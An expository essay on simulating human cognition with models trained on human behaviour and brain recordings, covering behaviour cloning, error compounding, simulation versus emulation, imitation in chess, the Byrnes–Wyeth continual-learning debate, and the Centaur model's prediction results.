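# Models trained on human behaviour and brain recordings as simulations of human cognition

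## What does it mean to simulate a person by imitation?

To build a computer model that imitates people, developers collect records of what people did in many situations, then adjust the model until its output in each situation resembles the human one. The records are usually of behaviour, such as written text, keystrokes, choices in laboratory experiments and answers to questionnaires. A smaller line of work uses recordings of brain activity from people who are reading, listening or making decisions. Once the model resembles people closely enough, its developers may describe it as a simulation of a person, or of human cognition in general. How accurate that description is depends on what exactly the model reproduces.

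People build these models for different purposes. Psychologists want a quick way to try out experiments. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes a research cycle in which a model generates synthetic behaviour for each newly designed task and is continually calibrated against human data kept out of its training. Such work has begun. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports fifty designed experiments, each run on 25 synthetic participants simulated by Centaur, a language model further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Survey researchers want simulated respondents on which to test a questionnaire before paying real ones. Simulated patients are also of interest in medicine. In *SimAI* (2026), 30 participants talked with simulated mental-health patients and rated them from 1 to 5 on qualities including authenticity and usefulness for training.

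A model of the brain itself would have other uses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce brains on computers, mentions basic science, faster testing of neurological and psychiatric treatments, and AI systems that might be easier to align with human values because their architecture mirrors ours. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the hope of safer AI first drew him to the subject, but that he has become less certain of it given the speed of AI development. There is a separate safety argument for imitating behaviour, which is that a system that acts like a decent person might share that person's restraint.

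### Behaviour cloning

The simplest method of imitation is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to give the action or answer that a recorded person gave in the same situation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a textbook, gives the example of a person using a keyboard to steer a figure towards a target and around obstacles in a three-dimensional scene. At every time step, the software stores the situation (where the figure is, which way it faces and where the obstacles are) paired with the action the person chose.

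Training then works through the list in small random batches. The model takes in a situation and puts out a probability for each possible action. An algorithm compares those probabilities with what the person did and shifts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, a little in the direction that makes the person's action more probable. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that produces programs for labelling photographs, with a human action in the place of the label. Written out, with s for a situation, a for the person's action, θ for the parameters and M for the number of pairs, training looks for the θ that minimises

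error(θ) = −(1/M) × the sum over all pairs of ln π(a | s, θ)

where π(a | s, θ) is the probability the model gives to action a in situation s.

The formula does not take into account whether an action was good. Reinforcement learning does, because it trains a model by reward for outcomes, and it needs no human example to copy. The textbook treats the formula's omission as a nuisance because human demonstrators overshoot turns and hesitate, and a faithful copy does too. Overshooting is a defect in a robot, but a simulation of a person has to reproduce it.

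Imitation is common in machine learning. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) pointed out that object recognition systems copy human labellers, translation systems copy human translators and transcription systems copy human transcribers, with reinforcement learning and game-playing programs as the main exceptions. A base language model, which is trained only to predict the next piece of text, can also be read as an imitator. The situation is the text so far, the action is whatever the writer put next, and the person copied is whoever wrote the page.

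Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training from an existing model's parameters, using new pairs from a smaller, chosen dataset. To make Centaur, for example, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) transcribed psychology experiments into text and counted the error only on the words that recorded a participant's response, so the model was not trained to predict the instructions.

### Scoring a prediction

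The usual measure of how well a model predicts people is negative log-likelihood, which is also what behaviour cloning minimises. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person did, so lower is better. If the model gave the person's actual choice a probability of 0.7, the error is 0.36. At a probability of 0.6 the error is 0.51, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. Researchers average the error over all the choices in a test, and confident mistakes raise that average sharply.

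How good a given error is depends on the task. A model that splits its probability evenly has an error of 0.69 when there are two options and 2.30 when there are ten, so an average of 0.6 is mediocre in one experiment and impressive in another. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that an error of 0 corresponds to perfect prediction of every human choice.

No model can predict people's choices perfectly, because people are inconsistent. Suppose a participant who repeatedly faces the same two options takes the left one 70% of the time, with no pattern to it. The best possible model gives the left option a probability of 0.7 and the right option 0.3, and its average error, measured as negative log-likelihood, is 0.61. This limit is the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how much people's responses or recordings vary from one measurement to the next. (For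 an error measure, where lower is better, the noise ceiling is a minimum.) The same reasoning applies to brain data. If a person hears one sentence twice and the two recordings differ, no single prediction from that sentence can match both.

### Two ways of running the same model

A low error usually comes from step-by-step prediction, in which the model receives the person's real choices so far and predicts the next one. In free-running generation, the model receives its own earlier choices instead. The two procedures are so similar in practice that the difference is easy to overlook. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) describes the text that a language model receives during an experiment. The text opens with the instructions and the first item, and after each trial the researchers append a choice and its outcome. They use the participant's choice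 for step-by-step prediction and a choice drawn at random from the model's own probabilities for free-running generation.

Predicting a person's choices step by step and letting a model run alone can give very different results, and Namazova and colleagues give a simple case. A participant chooses repeatedly between two options. For the first 50 trials, one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%; then the chances swap without warning. People notice after several trials and switch to the other option. Suppose a participant repeats their previous choice on 90 trials out of 100. A rule that always gives repetition a probability of 0.9 then scores 0.33, less than half the error of a coin flip. It goes badly wrong only on the few trials where the person switches, which are the trials the experiment was designed to study. When the rule runs alone, it tends to keep repeating its first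 choice, and the swap has no effect because the rule doesn't depend on reward. It did well in step-by-step prediction because it was given the participant's previous choices, which already reflected what the participant had learned.

Free-running generation is also harder because errors compound, even in much better models. Behaviour cloning trains a model on situations that people reached through their own actions. A small error takes the model into a slightly different situation, for which it has less relevant training data, so it makes more errors and moves further from the situations it was trained on. The textbook calls this mismatch between the training situations and the ones the model reaches covariate shift. One remedy, called DAgger, lets the model act, has the demonstrator label each situation it reached with the right action, and retrains the model on the enlarged dataset. In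 a kart-racing game, this led to fewer failed laps than plain behaviour cloning. But DAgger requires a demonstrator who stays available, which a researcher working from the records of an old psychology experiment does not have.

### Recording a brain and fitting a model to it

A neural recording measures brain activity over time. Recording methods differ in what they detect and how coarsely, and the options for humans are poor.

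| Method | What it measures | How coarsely |
|---|---|---|
| EEG (electrodes on the scalp) | Voltage changes across large areas near the brain's surface | Millisecond timing, but each signal sums the activity of millions of neurons |
| fMRI (a magnetic scanner) | Blood oxygen, which correlates with neural activity | Points of about 1 cubic millimetre across the whole brain; each averages tens of thousands of neurons over 1 to 3 seconds |
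| Implanted electrodes | Electrical impulses of individual neurons close by | Millisecond timing; in people, usually hundreds of neurons from a very small region |
| Calcium imaging | Light from a fluorescent protein that glows when a neuron is active | Individual neurons, up to about a million in a mouse, at 1 to 30 images a second, too slow to catch every impulse |

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, compares fMRI to shrinking a high-resolution phone video to a single grey pixel that flickers every two seconds. Calcium imaging would be far sharper, but it can't be used in people because it requires genetically modifying the neurons. The remaining option is electrodes, which limits recordings to patients. In one study that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers recorded a total of 596 neurons in eight surgical patients,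 typically for 10 to 20 minutes at a time. Implants that let paralysed people control a computer can record for years, but also only from a small patch of the brain.

Researchers usually begin by recording a person's brain activity in a scanner while the person reads a set of sentences. They run the same sentences through a language model and save its internal states, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an output. They then fit a regression, which finds the weighted sum of those numbers that best matches the measured activity in one brain region. Finally, they apply the weights to sentences not used in the fitting and calculate the correlation between predicted and measured activity. Binz and colleagues did this separately for each participant and region, with people who were making choices in the scanner.

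This procedure leaves the language model unchanged and fits only the weights used to predict the recordings from its internal states. Brain-tuning also fine-tunes the model itself so that its internal states predict the recordings better. A neural model, by contrast, outputs brain activity, and its builders fit it to recordings, to a map of the brain's wiring, or to both. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, recordings help to set the parameters that can't be determined from the wiring alone, and they provide the benchmark that the finished model has to meet.

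A good correlation shows that the model's internal states contain information that can be used to predict something about the brain's activity. It is much weaker evidence that the model and the brain compute in the same way, because very different computations on the same sentence can carry much of the same information.

### Prediction, generation and mechanism

Saying that a model simulates human cognition may mean that it predicts human responses, that it produces human-like behaviour when run on its own, or that it works internally as people do. People often conflate these claims, but each needs its own evidence. A model that predicts human responses should have low error on people whose data was not used in training. A model that generates human-like behaviour should show the same patterns as people in free-running trials, such as changing its choices over a few trials after the rewards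 swap. Testing whether a model shares human mechanisms requires examining its internals, or interfering with the model and checking that it fails where a person would.

The repetition rule shows that prediction can succeed where generation fails. A model can also generate humanlike behaviour without the right mechanism, and Namazova and colleagues accept this for some purposes. They compare it to AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence without modelling how the protein folds. A simulated participant could be useful in the same way, as a black box that behaves like a person, whereas a cognitive model should also reveal the processes behind the behaviour. A black box is enough for piloting a questionnaire, but anyone who uses a copy to predict behaviour in circumstances for which no human data exist is assuming, even if they don't say so, that it has the right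 mechanism.

### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, using terms from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A model simulates a target system if its outputs match the system's given the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever its internal process. It emulates the system if it matches those outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The level matters because a model could reproduce the signals between neurons but leave out the chemistry within them, and nobody yet knows which level is enough.

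Their illustration is a language model trained on one person's diary. It could reproduce the author's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the author's brain. This is a thought experiment, and a diary is an unusually thin record, but richer records have the same problem. More data rule out more wrong candidates, but many internal arrangements can fit the same record and still behave differently in situations it doesn't cover.

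Zanichelli and colleagues require even a "minimal brain emulation" to have, among other things, a complete and verified wiring diagram, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signalling systems, and a body. Language models have none of these, so Schons's guide classes them as highly successful simulations. His essay denies that they are "brain simulators" because their architecture differs from the brain's, but the two texts differ only in how they use the word "simulation". By the report's definition, a language model is a simulation to the extent that its outputs match a person's, regardless of its architecture.

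Calling a model an emulation does not mean it is accurate, either. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate, quantitative matter, so a model could have every required component but badly chosen parameters, and predict a person's behaviour worse than a language model does. This case is hypothetical for now, since Schons knows of no existing brain model that has all the components on even his shorter list of essentials.

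## How does copying people produce broad abilities, and where does it stop?

Behaviour cloning trains models only to predict what people do, yet the models also pick up abilities such as grammar, arithmetic and chess openings. This happens because people's actions depend on what they know and what they are trying to do, so a model that keeps track of those causes predicts the actions better.

### Why prediction requires knowledge

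Suppose that half the players in a collection of chess games are strong and half are weak. In a certain kind of position, strong players find the best move 90% of the time and weak players 50%. A model that ignores who is playing can only give the best move a probability of 70%. But if a player has just found the best move in five such positions in a row, there is about a 95% chance that the player is strong, and the probability of finding the best move in the next one rises to 88%. Estimating skill lowers the prediction error, so training favours models that do it, even if nobody has labelled the players. Inferring intentions also lowers the error. A player who has spent four moves bringing pieces towards the enemy king will probably attack, and a writer who opens a proof by assuming the opposite of the claim will probably reach a contradiction.

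In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained ChessFormers, small language models of 50 million parameters each, on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The models received only the characters that record the moves and the result, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To predict a legal move, they therefore had to infer from the text where the pieces stood. The team also mapped one model's internal states, and the layout of the map reflected which side was winning and who was playing. This is suggestive, although the model may not use that information.

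A base language model does the same with text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) as a special case of behaviour cloning. The unusual part is the number of people copied. If k demonstrators contribute equally to the data, the model with the lowest possible error gives action y in situation x the probability

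f(y | x) = (1/k) × the sum over all demonstrators i of f_i(y | x)

where f_i(y | x) is the probability that demonstrator i takes that action. In other words, it predicts the average of everyone. Real writers don't contribute equally to every page, so a good model has to weight them by how likely each was to have written the text so far. At the start of a document, thousands of writers fit. After a paragraph of tax law in a weary tone, few do. A base language model is therefore a behaviour cloner of many writers at once, and the text in front of it determines which of them it copies.

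Copying can also transfer skills that nobody knows how to write down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives the example of knowing how firmly to grasp a wet cup. But training data includes only the behaviour that was recorded. Published proofs omit the failed attempts that came before them, so a model can become good at producing finished proofs after seeing little evidence of how mathematicians find them.

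### What fine-tuning adds

A base model can already imitate many kinds of writers, so fine-tuning can either make it imitate one kind more consistently, which researchers call elicitation, or teach it something new. Both may produce the same change in behaviour. If a model answers medical questions badly before fine-tuning and well afterwards, it may have learned medicine, or it may have stopped imitating people on internet forums who don't know medicine.

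One way to tell whether fine-tuning taught a model a new ability or made an existing one appear more often is to sample the original model many times. If it gives the right answer 5% of the time, 100 attempts have a 99.4% chance of including a right one. Fine-tuning that raises the rate to 60% has mostly changed how often an existing ability appears. If thousands of attempts contain no right answer, there is much stronger evidence that fine-tuning taught the ability. The distinction is blurry, because a model may have all the parts of a skill and never combine them.

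The chess models are an unusually clear example of elicitation because their play improved without further training. Language models have a setting called temperature that controls how they sample. At a temperature of 1, the model draws each move according to its own probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues took a model trained only on players rated up to 1,000 and lowered its temperature from 1 to 0.001. The share of its moves that matched the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. The model's parameters did not change, so whatever produced the better moves was already there. The same model's original training is an example of teaching, since it began with no knowledge of chess and reached a rating of roughly 1,450 at the low temperature by imitating human games alone.

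Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model produces at least occasionally, because an attempt that never succeeds never earns a reward. *Physical AI* describes a comparison in which learning from human demonstrations solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods could not, perhaps because demonstrations can supply the first successes. Once the model sometimes succeeds, reinforcement learning can improve it beyond anything the demonstrators did.

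For a simulation of a person, the training target matters more than the gain in ability. Fine-tuning a model to imitate a person's records keeps that person as the target. Reinforcement learning replaces the target with a score, and the model loses any human habit that lowers the score. Even when the training is imitation, fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can change a model's character well outside the subject of the data. It is reasonable to ask how much Centaur learned from its fine-tuning and how much the fine-tuning brought out what the model had already learned.

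### Small errors over many steps

A model that acts alone has to continue from whatever situation its mistakes create. Suppose that at each step it has a 1% chance of departing from what the person would have done. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one departure is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the model always recovers at once, it will take an average of one bad step in 100. If it never recovers, because its training data contain nothing like the situation it is now in, the average is about 37.

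Without recovery, a longer task hurts twice: there are more chances to go wrong and more steps left to spend off course. In this example, going from 10 steps to 20 raises the expected number of bad steps from 0.53 to 1.97, nearly four times as many. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, made this into a general bound. Let ε be the model's error rate in the situations that the demonstrator reached, let H be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

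extra cost of the imitator ≤ ε × H²

This is the classical quadratic bound. It describes a worst case in which one mistake can spoil every later step, errors add up over the whole task, and nobody corrects the model. This worst case can occur even in a task with only three possible situations. But if a person could easily recover from a wrong move, and the demonstrator corrects the model as in DAgger, the error grows only in proportion to H.

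*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the long-standing conclusion that plain behaviour cloning suits only short tasks came partly from scoring each step separately as right or wrong. Adding up the negative log-likelihood of each step in a demonstration gives minus the logarithm of the whole demonstration's probability, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A model trained to minimise this sum is therefore fitting entire sequences of behaviour, and the resulting guarantee also covers entire sequences, including any drift.

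The older bound on the imitator's shortfall was proportional to H² × ln N / n, where H is the length of the task, N is the number of candidate models and n is the number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues reduced this to H × ln N / n for a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation. If the total reward doesn't grow with the length of the task, the bound no longer depends on H. They tested this prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where the shortfall did not grow with length. On text generation, the shortfall was largely independent of length, but the results were more complicated.

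This theorem assumes a consistent demonstrator, but people are inconsistent. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives the corresponding bound for a demonstrator who acts partly at random, which is H × √(ln N / n). Keeping the same total shortfall on a task ten times as long takes ten times as many demonstrations from a consistent demonstrator and a hundred times as many from an inconsistent one. Foster and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this larger increase in general, although it is avoidable where mistakes are easy to repair.

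Their theorem also assumes that one of the candidate models matches the demonstrator exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens when none does. They found cases in which one candidate stays close to the demonstrator over a whole sequence, but next-token training selects another whose error grows in proportion to the sequence's length. Changing the step-by-step training objective can't remove that growth. A different statistical method can, but it requires too much computation to be practical. I doubt that any finite model contains an exact copy of everyone who writes on the internet, so I expect simulated people to lose some fidelity with length. These are worst-case results, however, and they don't show how steep the loss is for any particular model.

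Imitation is harder when actions vary continuously, as steering angles and hand movements do, than when they are discrete, like text and button presses. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that if an imitator of continuous actions responds smoothly and without randomness, its error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even where disturbances die out by themselves. In a simulation built to be difficult, random control signals caused larger errors at first but ended up doing better than every learned controller, because their errors didn't accumulate. Predicting several actions at a time (action chunking) helped, and in theory so do demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations.

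Results from robot experiments are less clear-cut than the theorems. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), plain behaviour cloning that chose one action at a time had an average success rate of 0.5% across 51 manipulation tasks, and the best of five modified versions reached 9.8%. These results look like severe compounding error, but *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding error mattered a lot only with 100 demonstrations and had a modest influence from 200 to 1,000. Some of the difficulty seems to come from the demonstrators, whose actions may depend on earlier events as well as the present scene.

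Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, still consider several of these effects unexplained. For example, a real robot's performance often keeps improving while its model overfits, meaning that the model fits its training examples more closely but predicts new ones less well. Simulations often don't show such effects, partly because their demonstrator is usually a script, and scripts don't behave like people. The effects appeared only after Park and Levine gave their scripted demonstrators some human-like properties. This is a reason to be cautious about applying Foster and colleagues' robot and Atari results to people, because the demonstrator in those experiments was a program trained by reinforcement learning.

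### Outperforming the people copied

So far imitation has looked like a way to fall short of people. It can also exceed them, and the chess models show how.

Zhang and colleagues trained separate ChessFormers on games between players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500. They had each model play 300 games against Stockfish at three reduced levels of strength. At a temperature near 0, the first two models reached a rating of around 1,500, well above any player in their training data, but the third did not surpass the players it was trained on.

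Averaging explains how a model can outperform the players it copies. Suppose that in some position each of many players finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise makes one of four blunders, each with a probability of 10%. A model that samples moves at these frequencies, using a temperature of 1, also finds the best move 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their setting, the average of a group at this temperature can't do better than its best member. At a temperature near 0, the model in the example picks the most common move, so it plays the best move every time. The blunders are less common because different players blunder differently.

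The players can be good at different things. If one understands endgames and another understands openings, and each guesses at random elsewhere, the move of whoever knows the answer wins the vote. A model of a single player can also outplay that player if the player's mistakes are random, because sampling at low temperature leaves them out.

In the games Zhang and colleagues analysed, the gain was concentrated in a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits how weaker players often lose, by playing reasonably and then making one serious blunder.

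Averaging fails when people share a mistake. If 60% of players make the same mistake, a majority vote makes it every time, and the model does worse than its average demonstrator. Averaging also helps little when the demonstrators are too alike. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this held back the model trained on players rated up to 1,500. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player with added noise, but that a 1,500 player is not just a noisy 2,000 player. In support, they found that moves in the same position varied less as the rating limit rose. I find the explanation plausible, but the evidence comes from three datasets and from positions common enough to compare, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

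A vote is also limited to moves that somebody was reasonably likely to make. Zhang and colleagues state that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit, because it can reward a move that no person ever played.

### When a better player is a worse simulation

All this creates an awkward problem for anyone who wants a simulation. The blunders that averaging removes are part of what the people did.

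In the example above, a model that reproduces the players' frequencies has an average negative log-likelihood of 1.23, which is the noise ceiling. A sharpened model that gives the best move a probability of 99% and divides the remaining 1% among the four blunders plays much better chess. But it predicts the players worse, with an average negative log-likelihood of 2.40, because it gives a total probability of only 1% to the blunders, which make up 40% of the players' moves.

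A cruder measure, such as how often each model's chosen move matches a real player's, would hide this. The sharpened model matches about 60% of the time, even though it is less human. The faithful one matches only 40%, because it blunders as often as the players do but seldom makes the same blunder at the same moment.

A model that can't play legal chess is a poor simulation of a club player. Up to the player's own level, ability and fidelity tend to improve together, but beyond it, further gains in ability make the simulation less faithful. The same is presumably true of memory, arithmetic and patience. For example, a simulated participant who never loses count is a poor model of people who do.

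### A snapshot of a person, or a person who learns?

People also learn new things, and after a few months in a new field, someone can do things that appear in no record of their earlier behaviour. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems lack it. If someone explains a subject to a language model in one conversation, the model normally retains none of it in the next. Steven Byrnes and Cole Wyeth, two researchers who write about AI safety, disagree about whether imitation could reproduce a person's ability to keep learning.

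Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that imitation learning can't teach a model to keep learning. He imagines a language-model-style network watching another program learn the Atari game Breakout by reinforcement learning, from random play to expertise over a million steps. Developers then freeze the network's parameters and let it run. It may well have learned to play like the other program at a given stage. But to copy the learning itself, it would have to reproduce the effect of a huge number of parameter changes without changing any of its own parameters. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where such a process leads is to run it, which is no longer imitation learning.

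He applies this to an ordinary person, "Joe". A model might be good at imitating Joe both as he is today and as he would be after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics already in its training data. But he thinks the model can't get from one to the other the way Joe does, at least not in a way that would carry over to a field nobody has written about yet.

Language models do learn within a conversation. They adapt to examples, and they can write notes and read them back. Byrnes accepts that this can substitute for a small number of learning steps, but he doubts that it builds up. He imagines giving a linear algebra textbook to a model whose training text contained no linear algebra. The model has to understand matrices before it can understand eigenvectors, but reading doesn't change its parameters, so they are no better prepared for matrices on the hundredth reading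 than on the first. Writing notes doesn't solve this, because the model lacks the concepts to understand those too. A human student's brain, by contrast, changes as she studies.

One commenter objected that notes can do more than this implies. A model could write an explanation suited to itself, then work from that instead of the raw textbook. Reinforcement learning might train models to write such notes well. This is an empirical question, and as Byrnes says, nobody has run the linear algebra experiment.

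Wyeth's objection is more basic. People learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person should learn as well. If today's imitators don't, he blames today's algorithms, not imitation. Byrnes answered with a test case based on AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. In this test, AlphaZero's chess training stops at a rating of 2,500, and a second network is trained on the full record of that training. The second network then has to continue the improvement to 3,500 with its parameters frozen. Wyeth agreed that this would fail with present methods, but he expected a future imitator to manage it if it could also play about as many practice games as AlphaZero would.

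By that point, Wyeth and Byrnes disagree less than they first appear to. Wyeth mostly agrees that a frozen model reading its own context won't be enough, and he grants that imitating a learner requires a strong learning algorithm. He proposes that the imitator keep updating as it runs, with human data shaping how it updates. Byrnes accepts that this could work in principle if researchers had a family of learning algorithms that included the human one and used the data to find it, but he doubts that anyone could search such a family in practice. Learning algorithms are complicated, and even ambitious automated searches have explored only tiny spaces of them.

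I think Byrnes is right about models as developers usually run them, with fixed parameters and a limited context. I am much less sure of his wider claim, that imitation can never capture long-term learning, because it depends on how hard that search turns out to be. Long-term learning matters little in a typical psychology experiment, where participants learn for an hour or so and the whole history fits in the model's context, but it matters a great deal for a copy of a scientist meant to work for years on a new problem. The copy would either stay roughly as the person was when the records ended or change through some added learning process, and records of the person's past would be weak evidence about how that process would change it.

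## How does a model trained on psychology experiments predict human choices?

Most psychology experiments are short enough to suit a model with fixed parameters. In an early attempt to exploit this, *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) fine-tuned a language model on data from psychology experiments. The model predicted people's choices better than traditional cognitive models did in two kinds of decision-making task. Centaur applies the same idea on a much larger scale. A first version of the Centaur paper appeared in October 2024, and the results below come from the final version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025).

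### Turning an experiment into text

Centaur's training data, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The experiments include slot-machine games, gambles, memory tests, category learning and planning problems. The team used only experiments that had public trial-by-trial data and could be described in words without losing much information, so tasks that depend on fine visual or auditory detail are largely missing. Most participants came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries.

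The team transcribed every experiment by hand. Each document covers one participant's session, from the instructions to the last response. In an abridged example from a gambling task, the instructions say that the participant will choose between two lotteries by pressing N or U. The line for the first option begins "Lottery N offers 4.0 points with 80.0%" and then gives a 20% chance of nothing. A similar line offers a certain 3 points for U. The last line records that the participant pressed U, with double angle brackets around the letter to mark it as a human response.

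Lottery N is worth 3.2 points on average, so this person gave up a slightly higher average for certainty. A model that always predicted that people would maximise their points would get this trial wrong. To predict it well, a model needs an estimate of how much people dislike risk, which it can refine using the gambles the same person accepted or refused earlier in the document.

### Training on the responses only

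Centaur starts from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues kept all of these fixed and added low-rank adapters, which are small sets of new parameters alongside the existing ones. In each layer, Llama multiplies an incoming list of numbers X by a large table of parameters W. With an adapter, the output Y becomes

Y = XW + α × X L₁ L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are narrow tables that training can change, and α sets how much they count. If a layer takes in 8,000 numbers and puts out 8,000, W has 64 million entries. L₁ has only 8 columns and L₂ only 8 rows, so the two together have 128,000 entries. Over the whole model, the adapters amount to 0.15% of Llama's parameters, or roughly 100 million. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor. The model went through the data once, because further passes made it overfit.

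The training error counts only the human responses. Psych-101 has about 24 tokens of text for every choice, so an error that covered the whole text would mostly train the model to predict instructions, stimuli and payoffs. Payoffs would be an especially bad target because they come from the experimenter's software. Learning to predict that a slot machine will give 8 points, for example, teaches the model about the software instead of the person.

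Centaur can use the instructions and payoffs in its input to predict the next choice, but it isn't trained to generate them. Running Centaur without a human participant therefore requires a separate program to present the options and deliver the rewards.

### Predicting people it has not seen

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested its step-by-step predictions on the other 10%. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 specialised models that together cover most of the experiments. A specialised model is usually a short set of equations for one kind of task. In a slot-machine game, for example, it might estimate each machine's payoff and move that estimate slightly towards each new payoff from that machine.

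The first row of this table gives the results for new participants, and the other rows give the harder tests. All scores are average negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

| Test | Human responses | Centaur | Original Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 992,867 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 9,702 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
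| A third option in a two-option task | 510,154 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 99,204 | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

An error of 0.44 means that Centaur gave an average probability (geometric mean) of about 64% to what the person did, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat Llama in every experiment and the specialised models in all but one. Three versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for purposes such as reasoning and following instructions predicted people's behaviour no better than the original did, so not all fine-tuning improves these predictions.

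Binz and colleagues also report Cohen's d, which is the average difference divided by the spread of the individual scores. It was 0.20 against Llama and 0.18 against the specialised models. These are small effects by the usual convention, but people are inconsistent, so the scores for single choices vary widely, which lowers d.

The specialised models were at a disadvantage because each used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur could adapt its predictions to a participant's earlier responses in the session. In two experiments, the researchers could estimate the noise ceiling, which is intended as an upper limit on prediction accuracy, and Centaur substantially exceeded it. This was possible because the usual estimate treats each response as independent of the ones before, while Centaur uses patterns that run across trials. When the researchers had it predict each response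 without the rest of the session, Centaur only matched the specialised models. So in those two experiments, at least, its advantage came from using the participant's earlier responses.

### Three harder tests

Predicting the choices of new participants in a familiar experiment is a fairly easy test. Binz and colleagues also changed the experiments in three steps, each further from Centaur's training data.

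The first test gave Centaur a familiar task with a new cover story. In the two-step task, a participant chooses a spaceship, lands on a planet and asks an alien for treasure. Psych-101, Centaur's training data, contains this version but not one in which magic carpets replace the spaceships. Centaur's error in predicting choices in the carpet version was 0.51, well below Llama's, so it had learned more than how people respond to stories about spaceships.

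The next test changed the structure of the horizon task, a game with two slot machines, by adding a third option. This version is called Maggie's farm. Psych-101 has games with two options and games with more than three, but none with exactly three. Centaur's error was 0.42, while the specialised model's was 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 of random guessing. However, the specialised model's parameters came from the two-option game, so its error shows how badly those parameters transfer, and the model might do much better after refitting.

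The last test used logic questions based on the American law school admission test. The team had deliberately kept logical reasoning out of Psych-101, though the dataset does include reasoning about probabilities and causes. Centaur again improved on Llama, with a d of 0.23. There was no specialised model to compare it with, because Psych-101 contained no data similar enough to fit one. But Llama's training text before fine-tuning must have included plenty of logic puzzles and examples of people getting them wrong.

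The team tested Centaur on six more kinds of experiment that Psych-101 lacks, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur clearly beat Llama on five. On the sixth, a long sequential decision task, the difference was small and could be due to chance (p = 0.144). *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) later tested Centaur on other new tasks and found an average improvement of d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10). Centaur seems to generalise beyond its training experiments, though this evidence comes from the group that built it.

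### Letting Centaur run alone

These scores all measure step-by-step prediction, and even a crude rule like "repeat the last choice" can score well on that. Binz and colleagues therefore ran free simulations in three tasks and compared the results with people's.

In the horizon task, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points and people earned 52.78, each with a standard deviation of about 2.9. The team had set a margin of 3 points either way, and a statistical test indicated that the difference was within it (p = 0.02). This rules out a large difference but not a moderate one, since the margin is about one standard deviation and the observed difference is nearly half of one. Centaur also resembled people in how readily it tried the less familiar machine to learn about its rewards. Many language models rarely do this.

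The two-step task separates two ways of learning. Some people tend to repeat any first choice that led to treasure. Others choose based on which planet each spaceship usually reaches. Centaur's simulated participants included both types and mixtures of them. This is a stronger result than matching the average score, because a model could match the average even if none of its simulated participants resembled a real one.

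In the third task, a participant predicts the moves of another player in economic games, who is either a person or an artificial agent whose behaviour has matching statistics. Centaur predicted the human players with 64% accuracy and the artificial ones with 35%, and the original human participants had shown the same pattern. A program that was just good at prediction in general would probably not do so much worse on the artificial players.

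The horizon and two-step tasks both appear in Psych-101, so Centaur was trained on many sessions of each. Good step-by-step scores on new tasks don't show how it would behave when free-running in an unfamiliar task.

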